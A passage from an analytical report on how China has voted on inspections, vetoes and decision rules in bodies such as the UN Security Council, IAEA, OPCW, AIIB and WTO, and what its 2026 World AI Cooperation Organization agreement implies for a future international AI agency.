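China's support then weakened. In October 2017, two days before the investigators were due to report on a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, China abstained on a United States draft to renew their mandate again. Its delegate, Wu Haitao, supported the investigators' role but said the Council should have given members who wanted changes more time, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel investigating chemical weapons* (2017) reported that a Japanese draft of 17 November would have extended the investigation by just 30 days. China abstained on that draft too, although it would have allowed time for more talks, which makes its earlier explanation less convincing.

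China did vote for two Russian alternatives. One, in November 2017, would have renewed the investigation but told the investigators to revisit their finding that Syria was responsible for the Khan Shaykhun attack. The other, in April 2018, would have created a new investigation and left the Council to decide who was to blame. Neither passed. The second is particularly informative because it would have separated collecting evidence from judging it, and given the judgement to a body where China has a veto.

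### The Iran panel, September 2026

The Iran panel that China helped create in 2010 stopped work after the 2015 nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany say the snapback of UN sanctions in September 2025 also revived the sanctions committee and its panel. China and Russia say none of these came back.

China and Russia spent the next year preventing the panel from starting work. The Secretary-General proposed experts, but none were ever approved, the Associated Press reported. In March 2026 China and Russia declared that the Council "cannot proceed to re-establish" the Iran sanctions committee or the panel, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. In June they tried to stop the Council from meeting on the subject. They lost 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, and could not block the meeting because the veto does not apply to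 procedural votes (the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*). Liberia suggested that the UN Secretariat report on the sanctions in the meantime. A week before the September vote, the committee still had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September. The United States proposed extending it for a year. The Council voted on 17 September, after members argued again about whether the item was on its agenda. Eleven members voted in favour, China and Russia voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia again abstained.

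China's case was mainly legal. Ambassador Fu Cong told the Council that Resolution 2231, which had endorsed the nuclear deal, expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue (China Daily's *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN* (2026)). This is right only if the snapback three weeks earlier had no effect. Fu's deputy, Sun Lei, made that argument to the General Assembly, calling the attempt to restore the sanctions "legally and procedurally flawed" (China Daily's *China explains veto on Iran sanctions panel at UN General Assembly* (2026)). Sun said that the three European countries had broken their own commitments and skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure, and he blamed the crisis on the United States for leaving the deal and then attacking Iran during negotiations. He also argued that a fight over sanctions would get in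 the way of a diplomatic settlement.

France replied that the snapback had legally restored the 2010 resolution, that the Secretary-General had acknowledged this, and that the Council therefore had to renew the panel, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Britain accused Beijing and Moscow of choosing "to shield Iran". The American delegate, Jennifer Locetta, said they wanted to stifle reports about their own dealings with Tehran. Her accusation about their motive does not answer the legal argument, but it has some support, since Western media had reported in 2025 that ships were carrying sodium perchlorate, which is used to make missile fuel, from China to Iran.

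China's argument has some basis in the deal, which says that a complaining state should describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute process. But the three European governments had started that process in January 2020, and under Resolution 2231 the thirty-day clock started when any participant notified the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance, whether or not the others agreed. Under China's reading, states could block the clause by disputing the notification, even though the clause was designed to bypass their objections. The Secretariat and most of the Council have rejected that reading, though no court has ruled on it.

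The veto had little practical effect on monitoring, because the panel had never begun work. Those who recognise the sanctions still consider them in force, and the committee has no expiry date. Anadolu reported that the United States would now focus on getting the committee a chair and updating its lists.

### Did China object to monitoring or to its legal basis?

China can point to a decent record of supporting oversight of Iran. It voted for the 2006 resolution that created the sanctions committee and the 2010 resolution that asked for the panel, and in 2010 its ambassador called on all states to carry out the new measures, according to China Daily (2010). Its unsuccessful September 2025 draft to extend the nuclear deal by six months encouraged Iran to keep working with the IAEA (Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025)). A government that believes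 the sanctions never returned can hardly vote to pay experts to monitor them, so the legal objection is enough to explain the September veto without any hostility to monitoring.

The dispute over legality can't explain China's other votes. Nobody disputed the legal basis of the North Korea panel in 2024 or the Syria investigation in 2017, and China declined to support either one. It could have voted yes without harming Syria or North Korea, because Russia's veto would have defeated both drafts anyway. The legal dispute may have led China to veto a draft it would otherwise have abstained on, but its support for monitors had faded well before that dispute began.

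### Votes without a veto

China's votes at the IAEA and the OPCW are a clearer test of its position on inspectors, because it has no veto in either organisation and the inspectors work under treaties that the inspected states have joined.

| Date | Body | Decision | For–against–abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2005 | IAEA Board | Find Iran in non-compliance | 22–1–12 | Abstained |
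| Feb 2006 | IAEA Board | Report Iran to the Security Council | 27–3–5 | In favour |
| Jun 2018 | OPCW members | Let staff identify users of chemical weapons in Syria | 82–24, abstentions not counted | Against |
| Apr 2021 | OPCW members | Suspend Syria's voting rights | 87–15–34 | Against |
| Jun 2025 | IAEA Board | Find Iran in non-compliance | 19–3–11 | Against |
| Nov 2025 | IAEA Board | Demand a prompt account of Iran's enriched uranium and bombed sites | 19–3–12 | Against |
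| Sep 2026 | IAEA Board | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23–3–8 | Against |

The June 2025 finding concerned the safeguards agreement under which Iran had accepted inspectors decades earlier. It came before the snapback and did not depend on it. China still voted no, arguing that pressure would make a diplomatic solution harder. In 2006 China had voted to report Iran to the Security Council over the same kind of obligation. Iran's nuclear programme was more advanced by 2025, so a change in the evidence can't explain why China changed its vote. Relations with Washington probably explain more of it.

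The November 2025 vote is the hardest to reconcile with China's claim to support verification. American and Israeli strikes that June had hit Iran's nuclear sites, and inspectors could no longer confirm where its highly enriched uranium was. The resolution asked Iran for information and access, which safeguards are meant to provide, and imposed no penalty. China objected that the strikes had interrupted the inspections and that the Board was now putting pressure on the country that had been hit.

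China's worry about findings of blame is reasonable. Israel attacked Iran the day after the IAEA's June 2025 finding, and the bombing of Iraq began the day after Butler's report in 1998. Israel had planned its attack long before, so the IAEA did not cause it. Still, a government could fairly conclude from these episodes that others may use an inspector's finding to justify war, even when the inspectors don't intend this.

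After Russia's vetoes ended the Security Council's investigation, Britain called a special session of the OPCW's members and proposed that the organisation's own staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71 of 106, and got 82. China argued that the chemical weapons treaty gave the staff no such power and that members should not extend the treaty by a vote. That November, China and Russia proposed a group of experts to review the decision, but the proposal lost by 82 to 30.

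In Beijing's view, a majority had added a new power to a treaty that China had joined on other terms. To prevent this in an AI agency, China would have reason to ask for a closed list of what inspectors may do, which only an amendment could lengthen. A veto over individual inspections would not be enough, because a majority could still create new kinds of findings.

China has lost five of the seven votes in the table, but it has stayed in both organisations and kept admitting their inspectors. It can tolerate defeat in a technical agency, at least when the case is against another country.

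### Inspectors in China

China accepts routine checks on its own territory, but on terms that vary a lot between treaties. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1989, is voluntary because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. China lists civilian facilities that the IAEA may inspect, can remove them from the list, and keeps its military sites off it. The IAEA has selected only a few of the listed facilities. The other four recognised nuclear powers have similar arrangements. In an AI agency, this model would let Beijing decide which data centres inspectors could see.

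The chemical weapons treaty is stricter. Every member has to declare plants that handle listed chemicals above fixed quantities, and the OPCW chooses which to visit. China has one of the world's largest chemical industries and has received hundreds of inspections since 1997. It accepted this rule when it applied to all members equally and the thresholds were technical. It also gained from the treaty, which obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China in 1945. The closest equivalent for AI would be a duty to declare every data centre above a certain computing capacity.

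China hosts eleven stations and a laboratory in the worldwide network that detects nuclear tests. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, and its first station was certified only twenty years after it signed. China was slow even though these stations are among the least intrusive forms of verification, since they record tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles without anyone entering a weapons site.

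In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran and shadowed it for weeks. China eventually agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, with American experts present. The inspectors found none of the ingredients, but the United States did not apologise.

Diplomats were finishing or implementing two arms control treaties in those years, and both allow inspections on demand. Under the chemical weapons treaty, any member can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The 41-member Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of all its members agree within twelve hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accused state has no vote, so China would need 31 other governments to block an unwanted inspection. China had argued for stronger protection against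 abusive requests, but ratified the treaty without it. The United States, by contrast, passed a law allowing its president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

This is the strongest evidence against the view that China would never join an agency without a veto over inspections of its own territory. But no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, of China or anyone else. Beijing may have expected, correctly so far, that it would never need the right it was giving up. The treaty also lets the host protect secrets through "managed access", for instance by covering equipment or limiting which rooms inspectors enter. This works reasonably well for a chemical plant, but covering the machines in a data centre would hide much less, because the sensitive material is the software and data on them.

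China got more of what it wanted in the test-ban negotiations. The draft treaty let a simple majority of the 51-member Executive Council approve an inspection. China wanted to require two-thirds, and settled with the United States on 30 votes.

| Rule for approving a test-ban inspection | Votes needed out of 51 | Members needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier draft | 26 | 26 |
| Final treaty | 30 | 22 |
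| China's demand | 34 | 18 |

China also objected to inspections based on national intelligence, which would have mostly favored the United States. It lost most of that argument, since the treaty lets states use their own technical intelligence, though not espionage. China's demand on voting was strikingly modest. The inspections could have reached its own test site at Lop Nur, yet it asked for a blocking minority of 18 when it might have asked for a veto. It had a good reason not to ask for a veto, because the other nuclear powers would have wanted one as well. The treaty has never entered into force, so this bargain is also untested.

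In early 2021 an international team working with the World Health Organization (WHO) spent four weeks in China studying the origins of Covid-19. China had agreed to the visit, and 17 Chinese experts worked alongside 17 from abroad. In their joint report, they called a laboratory escape "extremely unlikely". In July the WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, proposed a second study that would include audits of laboratories in the area where the first cases appeared. Zeng Yixin, deputy head of China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan as disrespectful of common sense and arrogant towards science.

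China said that the first study had dealt with the laboratory theory and that the search should move to other countries. It also had reason to suspect a political motive, since President Joe Biden had two months earlier ordered American intelligence agencies to investigate the same question. But an audit could have tested the laboratory theory in a way that the first study had not. In 2025 the WHO's advisory group reported that China had still not supplied genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or records of the laboratories' work and safety.

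No treaty required China to let the auditors in, and the WHO could not compel it to do so by a vote. The proposed audit was an inspection on demand that might have led to a finding of blame for millions of deaths. An investigation of a serious AI accident in a Chinese laboratory would be much the same. If the agency's treaty left access to be negotiated after the accident, the Wuhan case is a fair guide to what would happen.

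In August 2022 the UN human rights office reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslim groups in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. Western governments asked the Human Rights Council, where China has one of 47 votes and no veto, only to debate the report. The motion failed by 17 votes to 19, with 11 abstentions. China had lobbied hard, and most of the states that voted with it were developing countries. The motion would have passed if two of the states that voted no had voted yes, so China would be taking a risk if it relied on a similar majority to block action on a report about its leading AI companies.

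## What voting power has China sought in other international organisations?

China inherited its veto in the Security Council, and it joined the IAEA a generation after other states had written the statute. Since 2001 it has helped found several organisations, and their treaties show what China asked for, or at least accepted, when the rules were still being negotiated.

China helped found new institutions partly because it was dissatisfied with the rules it had inherited at older ones. Beijing took over China's seats at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in 1980. China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Yet China has only about 6% of the votes at the IMF and at the World Bank, while the United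 States can block amendments at both by itself.

China's request for a larger share could amount to a request for a veto, since 17.7% of the votes would be enough to block IMF amendments, which need 85%. China would probably get somewhat less than 17.7% even if the other members applied the IMF's quota formula strictly, because the formula also counts openness to trade, reserves and the variability of a country's payments, as Forethought notes.

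Other members have given China posts more readily than votes. The IMF created an extra deputy managing director's post in 2011, which by custom a Chinese citizen has held since, and a Chinese citizen has been one of the World Bank's managing directors since 2024. But the Congressional Research Service reports that many observers trace China's decision to found its own bank to its small voting share.

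### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) lends for roads, power grids and similar projects. It opened in Beijing in 2016 with 57 prospective founding members, and neither the United States nor Japan has joined.

The treaty, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015), gives members votes in three ways. Each share carries one vote, each founder gets 600 extra votes, and all members divide 12% of the total equally. China's founding share works out as follows:

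- The founders' allotment was about 981,500 shares, of which China's was 297,804, or 30.34%.
- The founders' bonus adds 57 × 600 = 34,200 votes.
- Shares and bonuses together make up 88% of all votes, so the total is (981,500 + 34,200) ÷ 0.88, or about 1,154,000.
- China's equal portion of the remaining 12% is about 2,400 votes.
- China therefore has 297,804 + 600 + 2,400, or about 300,800 votes, which is 26.06% of the total.

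The Congressional Research Service now puts China's share of the votes at 26.4%. The most important decisions need a "super majority", meaning two-thirds of the governors (one for each member) holding at least three-quarters of all votes. The other members together hold 73.6%, so they can't reach that threshold without China. Because the threshold is a share of all votes rather than of votes cast, China can block a decision by abstaining or staying away, which it can't do in the Security Council.

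| AIIB rule | Decisions | Can China block alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Every governor | Changing members' rights to leave, to limited liability, or to buy their portion of new shares | Yes, as can any member |
| Two-thirds of governors with 75% of all votes | Raising the bank's capital or one member's shareholding; letting Asian members' holdings fall below 75%; aiding unusual recipients; raising the lending limit; diverting income to other purposes; changing the board's size or making it resident; electing, suspending or removing the president; suspending or restoring a member; amending the treaty; closing the bank and distributing its assets | Yes |
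| 75% of all votes, on the board of directors | Major operational and financial policies; delegating authority to the president | Yes |
| Over half the governors with over half of all votes | Admitting members; new types of financing; creating subsidiaries | No |
| Over half the votes cast | Ordinary loans; the annual plan and budget; disputes about what the treaty means | No |

Global Trade Review's *AIIB launches with China behind the wheel* reported that China could veto the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's investments, but the bank's founding treaty requires only a simple majority to approve an ordinary loan. China can block changes to the rules by itself but needs allies to stop a project.

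China can accept a weak rule on admitting members to the AIIB because the bank's treaty deals with Taiwan separately. Members of the Asian Development Bank (ADB) may apply to the AIIB, and Taiwan has belonged to the ADB since 1966. But if an applicant is not sovereign, the member responsible for its international relations must present or approve the application. Beijing says this member is China. Taiwan tried to join in 2015 and was not admitted. China might also settle the question of Taiwan in an AI agency through an eligibility clause, and then accept majority voting on other applicants.

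### Did China seek the veto?

In March 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese negotiators had offered to forgo a veto in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) to attract European governments. A few months later the newspaper reported that China would have a veto after all, according to Dawn's *China to have veto power in AIIB*. When governments signed the bank's treaty, China's vice finance minister, Shi Yaobin, said that China had not deliberately sought a veto. Shi called China's share a natural result of rules that all the founders had agreed on, and said it would shrink as new members joined.

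The first half of this is plausible. The founders allotted shares mainly by the size of members' economies, and China's share is close to what that formula gives. China did not invent the three-quarters threshold for major decisions, since the Asian Development Bank also uses it, although no member there has a quarter of the votes. But China's veto depended partly on Japan's decision not to join. By a rough calculation, the same formula would have given China about 23% of the votes if Japan had joined, too few to block a major decision alone.

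The promise that China's voting share would be diluted was misleading. The bank's membership has nearly doubled since 2015, but China's share is slightly higher than the founding figures implied. It could not have fallen far, because the treaty authorises only a million shares, and if members bought them all, China would still have about 25.5% of the votes, enough to keep its veto. The bank can issue more shares only by a super majority, which needs China's consent, and China would then have the right to buy its portion.

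A simple majority of votes settles disputes about the meaning of the bank's treaty, so the other members could in theory interpret China's veto more narrowly. China complained of something similar when the OPCW's members voted to give the organisation's staff a new power, but it accepted the risk in the bank, where it expected to have influence.

Much of that influence comes through the president. China can block the election or removal of a president. Both presidents so far have been Chinese. Jin Liqun was succeeded in January 2026 by Zou Jiayi, a former vice minister of finance. The German campaign group Urgewald said in *AIIB moves closer to Beijing's center of power* (2026) that the appointment brought the bank nearer to Beijing's leadership. The president also has delegated power to approve projects, according to AIIB (2026), so some loans do not need a vote of the directors.

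In 2023 the AIIB's Canadian communications director resigned, alleging that the Communist Party "dominated" the bank. The bank denied this, but Canada suspended its participation. However, the bank had put its lending to Russia on hold in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. It evidently cared more about its standing with investors than about helping China's closest partner.

### Equal shares and consensus

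China has not asked for a blocking share everywhere. The table below compares the AIIB with other bodies that China helped to design, including the BRICS reserve fund, a pool of emergency loans set up by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

| Body | China's votes | Rule for major decisions | Partners China needs to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, 2001 | One of ten members | Consensus | None |
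| ITER fusion project, 2006 | About 10% | Unanimity | None |
| Chiang Mai currency arrangement, 2010 | 28.41% with Hong Kong | Consensus; two-thirds of votes for loans | None; for loans, one large partner |
| New Development Bank, 2014 | 20% at founding | Two-thirds of votes, including four of the five founders | One founder |
| BRICS reserve fund, 2014 | About 40% | Consensus; simple majority for loans | None; for loans, one large partner |
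| AIIB, 2015 | 26.4% | Two-thirds of members with 75% of votes | None |

The New Development Bank, based in Shanghai, is the clearest exception to the AIIB pattern. The same five countries founded it and the reserve fund. China's economy was larger than the other four combined, and China reportedly would have accepted unequal contributions, but India in particular wanted equality. Each founder subscribed a fifth of the initial capital and received a fifth of the votes. Two founders together can block a major decision, but one cannot. New members have since slightly reduced each founder's share, though the treaty guarantees the founders together at least 55% of the votes.

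In the Chiang Mai arrangement, through which East Asian governments lend each other currency in a crisis, China accepted the same voting power as its rival Japan. AMRO's *Members and Voting Power* (2026) lists mainland China with 25.43% of the votes and Hong Kong with 2.98%, which add up to exactly Japan's 28.41%. The ten Southeast Asian members together also have 28.41%, and South Korea has the rest. The negotiators must have wanted this symmetry, because neither economic size nor basic votes would have produced it. Loans need two-thirds of the votes, so neither China nor Japan can block a loan alone.

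ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is the only body in the table that has both China and the United States as members, and the only one devoted to an advanced technology. Votes are weighted by contribution. According to Forethought, the European Union has 45% and every other member has about 10%. China could accept such a small share because many decisions must be unanimous, including those on the director-general, the budget, new members and amendments. But ITER builds one machine and does not inspect its members' laboratories, so it is an imperfect guide to what China would demand in an AI agency.

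The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a political and security bloc in Eurasia, works by consensus, which has constrained China as well as protecting it. In June 2025 India refused to sign a joint statement at a meeting of defence ministers that China hosted in Qingdao, and the meeting ended without one. The bloc's charter makes one exception, which is that a member can be suspended or expelled without its own consent if all the others agree. China gave up little by accepting this, since Russia and Pakistan would both have to agree to act against it.

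The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation issued a declaration on AI in September 2025. It calls for a central UN role, respect for sovereignty and voluntary cooperation, but proposes no voting rules. The text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* lists the leaders of every member except India, nine of the ten.

Voting power matters less in the International Organization for Mediation, a Hong Kong-based body that 33 states founded by treaty in May 2025. A mediator helps governments reach an agreement but can't impose one, so a state can protect itself by refusing the mediation or the settlement. China promoted the organisation as an alternative to courts and gave up very little control by joining.

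Financial contributions explain much of the difference between these bodies. China got a blocking share of its own in the AIIB, where it supplied 30% of the capital and the next largest founder, India, supplied 8.5%. In the New Development Bank, where the founders paid equal amounts, China accepted equal votes. But contributions can also be negotiated. China agreed to contribute no more than its partners when they refused to join as junior partners, and it matched Japan's contribution in the Chiang Mai arrangement. If the United States joined an AI agency, these equal arrangements would be the closer precedent.

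In all six bodies in the table, China can block major decisions alone or with one partner. Six cases are few, though, and most are small clubs. In the negotiations on the nuclear test ban, a treaty meant for the whole world, China asked only that 18 votes be enough to block an inspection. It may have asked for less because it had less leverage over a near-universal treaty, or because it thought a large group of developing countries would protect it.

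### Where other members can outvote China

Most UN technical agencies give each state one vote. China has sought influence in these agencies by getting its nationals elected to lead them. In 2020 Chinese citizens headed four of the UN's fifteen specialised agencies, those for food and agriculture, telecommunications, civil aviation and industrial development. No other country's citizens headed more than one. The head of an agency appoints staff, drafts the budget and helps decide which proposals members see.

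China won these posts with the votes of developing countries. In 2019 Qu Dongyu won the election to lead the Food and Agriculture Organization in the first round, with 108 of 191 votes. A rival from Cameroon had withdrawn after China forgave some of Cameroon's debt, though nobody has shown that the debt relief caused the withdrawal. In March 2020 China's candidate to lead the World Intellectual Property Organization, which covers patents and copyright, lost 55 to 28 to a US-backed Singaporean. China accepted the result and stayed in the organisation. By 2023 Qu was the only Chinese head left, so these posts gave China influence for a few years but no permanent control.

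A country can influence an organisation's staff without holding its top post. The Congressional Research Service lists reports that Chinese officials pressed the World Bank's Taiwanese employees to obtain Chinese passports, blocked publication of a report on reforming state companies, and pushed for a better Chinese ranking in a well-known bank publication. China has about 6% of the bank's votes. If these allegations are accurate, an AI agency would need to protect its evaluators from pressure under any voting rule.

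In July 2026, three months after China vetoed Bahrain's draft resolution in the Security Council, the Gulf states asked the governing council of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping, to condemn Iran over the Strait of Hormuz. This allows a direct comparison with the Security Council, because China is one of the IMO council's 40 elected members but no member has a veto. The debate on shipping lanes lasted a day and a half, according to *IMO Council, 137th Session* (2026), a report by InterManager, an association of ship managers.

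The council "strongly condemned" Iran's attacks on its neighbours and on ships, and demanded that Iran remove its mines and restrictions. It told governments not to recognise Iran's claim of sovereignty over the strait. It also recalled that states may take "strictly defensive measures" to protect their vessels, wording similar to, but milder than, the passage on escorts that China had rejected in April. In the same session, the council passed a general resolution, led by Singapore, on free passage through straits (Lin, 2026, *UN shipping agency backs free navigation in natural straits, rejects Iran tolls*).

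Press TV's *Russia, China reject UAE-drafted IMO resolution on Strait of Hormuz as one-sided* (2026) is the main source for China's opposition. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with a motive to publicise foreign support for Iran, but its account fits InterManager's, which records that unnamed members found parts of the text unbalanced. The decision passed anyway, but it was not binding, according to Reuters' *Countries Must Reject Iran Efforts to Control Hormuz, UN Agency Document Says* (2026), so China did not have to do anything as a result. Washington and Tehran had also signed a memorandum in June, which made the text less likely than the April draft to be used to justify a war.

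In May the IMO's safety committee had already passed a resolution against Iran by 59 votes to 2, with 33 abstentions and 27 delegations not taking part, according to *UAE fails to build consensus against Iran at IMO* (2026), from the Iranian state news agency IRNA. The 59 were slightly less than half of the 121 delegations, but the IMO, like the IAEA, does not count abstentions.

China was also the target of a complaint at the July meeting. Panama's Supreme Court had struck down port concessions held by a Hong Kong company. Panama told the council that port inspectors in one country had since begun detaining Panamanian-flagged ships in abnormal numbers. It said these ships accounted for more than half of all detentions in the region in one month. The United States and five Latin American and Caribbean countries accused China by name. China replied that its inspections were lawful, followed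 fatal collisions in its waters and did not single out any country. Panama disputed the accidents. If Panama's figures are right, China used a technical power to inspect ships to retaliate, and no IMO voting rule could have prevented it.

### Courts that China has refused

China can't lobby the judges of an international court or trade votes with them, as it can with governments. In 1972, soon after taking over China's UN seat, Beijing cancelled Taipei's general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction. Beijing has never issued one of its own, although a Chinese judge has sat on the court for most of the time since 1985. Other states therefore can't sue China there unless it consents, either for the particular case or in a treaty.

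In July 1998 governments adopted the statute of the International Criminal Court by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. China and the United States both voted against it. Wang Guangya, who led the Chinese delegation, objected that the court could try citizens of countries that had not accepted its authority. He also objected that the statute covered civil wars and crimes committed in peacetime, and that the prosecutor could open an investigation without a request from a state or the Security Council. The last objection would apply equally to an inspector at an AI agency who could open a case without such a request.

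China's most important refusal came under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which it ratified in 1996. The convention makes dispute settlement compulsory but lets states exclude certain subjects. In August 2006 China excluded all of those subjects, including maritime boundaries, historic title and military activities. This was legitimate, and Britain, France and Russia have made similar declarations.

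The Philippines took China to arbitration in 2013. It asked the arbitrators to decide which rocks and reefs in the South China Sea could generate maritime zones, and whether China had historic rights to resources there, but not who owned the islands or where the boundary ran. China refused to take part, saying that this distinction was artificial and that the case was really about sovereignty and boundaries. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China's claim to historic rights inside its "nine-dash line" had no legal basis. China declared the award null and void.

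China's argument had some basis, since the status of a reef does affect where a boundary might go. But the convention lets the tribunal decide disputes about its own jurisdiction, and the tribunal had considered China's objections and rejected most of them. China had accepted that rule when it ratified the convention, yet it treated its own reading of its exemption as final. An AI treaty with an exemption for military systems would have the same problem unless it specified who decides whether a data centre is military, and even then China might not accept the decision.

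### Compulsory rulings on trade

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the main evidence that China can accept binding judgement. When China joined in December 2001, it accepted a system in which any member can bring a complaint and the accused can't stop the case. A panel of trade experts hears the case, and its report becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. No state can therefore block a ruling alone, as it could under the usual consensus rule.

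Other WTO members have since brought about fifty complaints against China. It has generally taken part in the proceedings and changed at least some of the offending measures after losing. For example, after a 2014 ruling it abolished export quotas on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. No complainant appears to have obtained WTO authorisation to retaliate against China for failing to comply.

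Scholars dispute the quality of this compliance. Weihuan Zhou's *China's Implementation of the Rulings of the World Trade Organization* (2019) finds that China's overall record is good, but that it often makes the smallest change it can defend. Timothy Webster called the pattern "paper compliance" in a 2014 article of that name. For example, China lost a case about foreign card companies in 2012, but American Express could not start processing local-currency payments there until 2020, and Mastercard had to wait even longer. China's 2025 rare-earth export controls, which it justified on security grounds, also restored much of the power it had surrendered after the 2014 ruling.

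Still, China has sometimes supported compulsory rulings more than the United States has. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until the body stopped working in December 2019. A losing government could then escape a final ruling by appealing to a body with no members. In 2020 China, the European Union and others agreed to settle appeals between them through binding arbitration instead. In July 2025 the arbitrators ruled largely against China in a European case about technology patents.

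Several features of the WTO made these terms tolerable. China had negotiated for fifteen years to get secure access to foreign markets, and membership required accepting dispute settlement. The same procedure binds its rivals, and China has used it to bring more than twenty complaints. Penalties are also limited. A losing government has to change its policy but normally pays nothing for past harm, and the winner may retaliate only in proportion to its continuing losses. The panels work mainly from laws, statistics and documents that governments submit, so China can lose a case without admitting foreign inspectors to its factories.

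## What voting rules did China write for its own AI organisation?

China gave itself no veto and no extra votes in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed and which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine governments signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. Neither the United States nor any member of the European Union has joined, so China had more freedom to set the voting rules than it would have in almost any other negotiation about AI.

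### From a UN institution to one in Shanghai

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. The initiative's language on sovereignty was mainly a warning to suppliers: "We should respect other countries' national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws." It also opposed exclusive groups that held back other countries' AI. It supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about creating an international institution to govern AI, and called for developing countries to have more say.

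In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution (78/311) on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, including the United States. The resolution supported a central role for the UN but gave it no authority over anyone's AI. China and Zambia then set up a Group of Friends in New York to promote AI capacity-building. The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) endorsed such work in their 2025 declaration, according to gmt8press (2025). Zambia and most SCO members later joined WAICO.

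Premier Li Qiang proposed the new organisation at an AI conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). The conference released an action plan the same day (Digital Watch Observatory, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). According to a summary by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, *Toward a Shared Future*, the plan had 13 priorities and urged governments to follow "principles of sovereignty, openness, fairness, and cooperation". The plan called the UN the main channel for governing digital technology and backed two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

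China could support both of these without giving up much. A draft of their terms, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), noted that the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". Under the version the General Assembly adopted in August 2025, the panel's 40 experts write reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and governments discuss them at the Dialogue, which first met in July 2026. Neither body can produce binding rules. The United States still voted against appointing the experts in February 2026, and lost by 117 to 2. China looks cooperative by comparison, but its support for bodies that can only write reports and hold discussions is weak evidence that it would accept an agency that could carry out inspections.

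WAICO is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent organisation that "follows the purposes of the UN Charter". In less than three years, China had gone from favouring an institution discussed within the UN to founding one outside it. The UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, which made it easier for China to present WAICO as consistent with that initiative. But negotiations inside the UN would have included the United States and the EU, and China would have had much less control over the text.

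### What the agreement provides

The table below follows the article-by-article account by Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece.

| Article | Subject | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Purposes | Make human-centred AI available to all; cooperate in a non-discriminatory environment; narrow the gap between rich and poor countries; address risks together |
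| 3 | Functions | Civilian AI only: match supply with demand, train people, align strategies, rules and technical standards, support open-source work, and promote convergence with UN processes |
| 5 | Organs | A Council and a Secretariat; the Council can add subsidiary bodies |
| 6 | Council | Makes the decisions; elects a chairperson at its annual plenary "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution" |
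| 7 | Voting | Two-thirds of members must attend; decisions are by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of members present and voting |
| 9 | Finance | Annual contributions from members; donations with the Council's approval; income from projects |
| 10 | Membership | Open to all states; the Council approves applications |
| 15 | Entry into force | After three ratifications |
| 17 | Withdrawal | Written notice of at least a year; debts remain payable |

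Nothing in WAICO's list of functions lets it enter a data centre, judge whether a member has broken a rule, or punish one that has. Three days after the signing, Xinhua said that joining would not bring "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on any country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some constraints, but the message to prospective members was that they would keep full control of their own AI.

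A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, treated China's 2025 announcement as the starting point for a treaty organisation with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance, with the IAEA as its precedent. The agreement is weaker because it includes only part of the work on standards and no monitoring.

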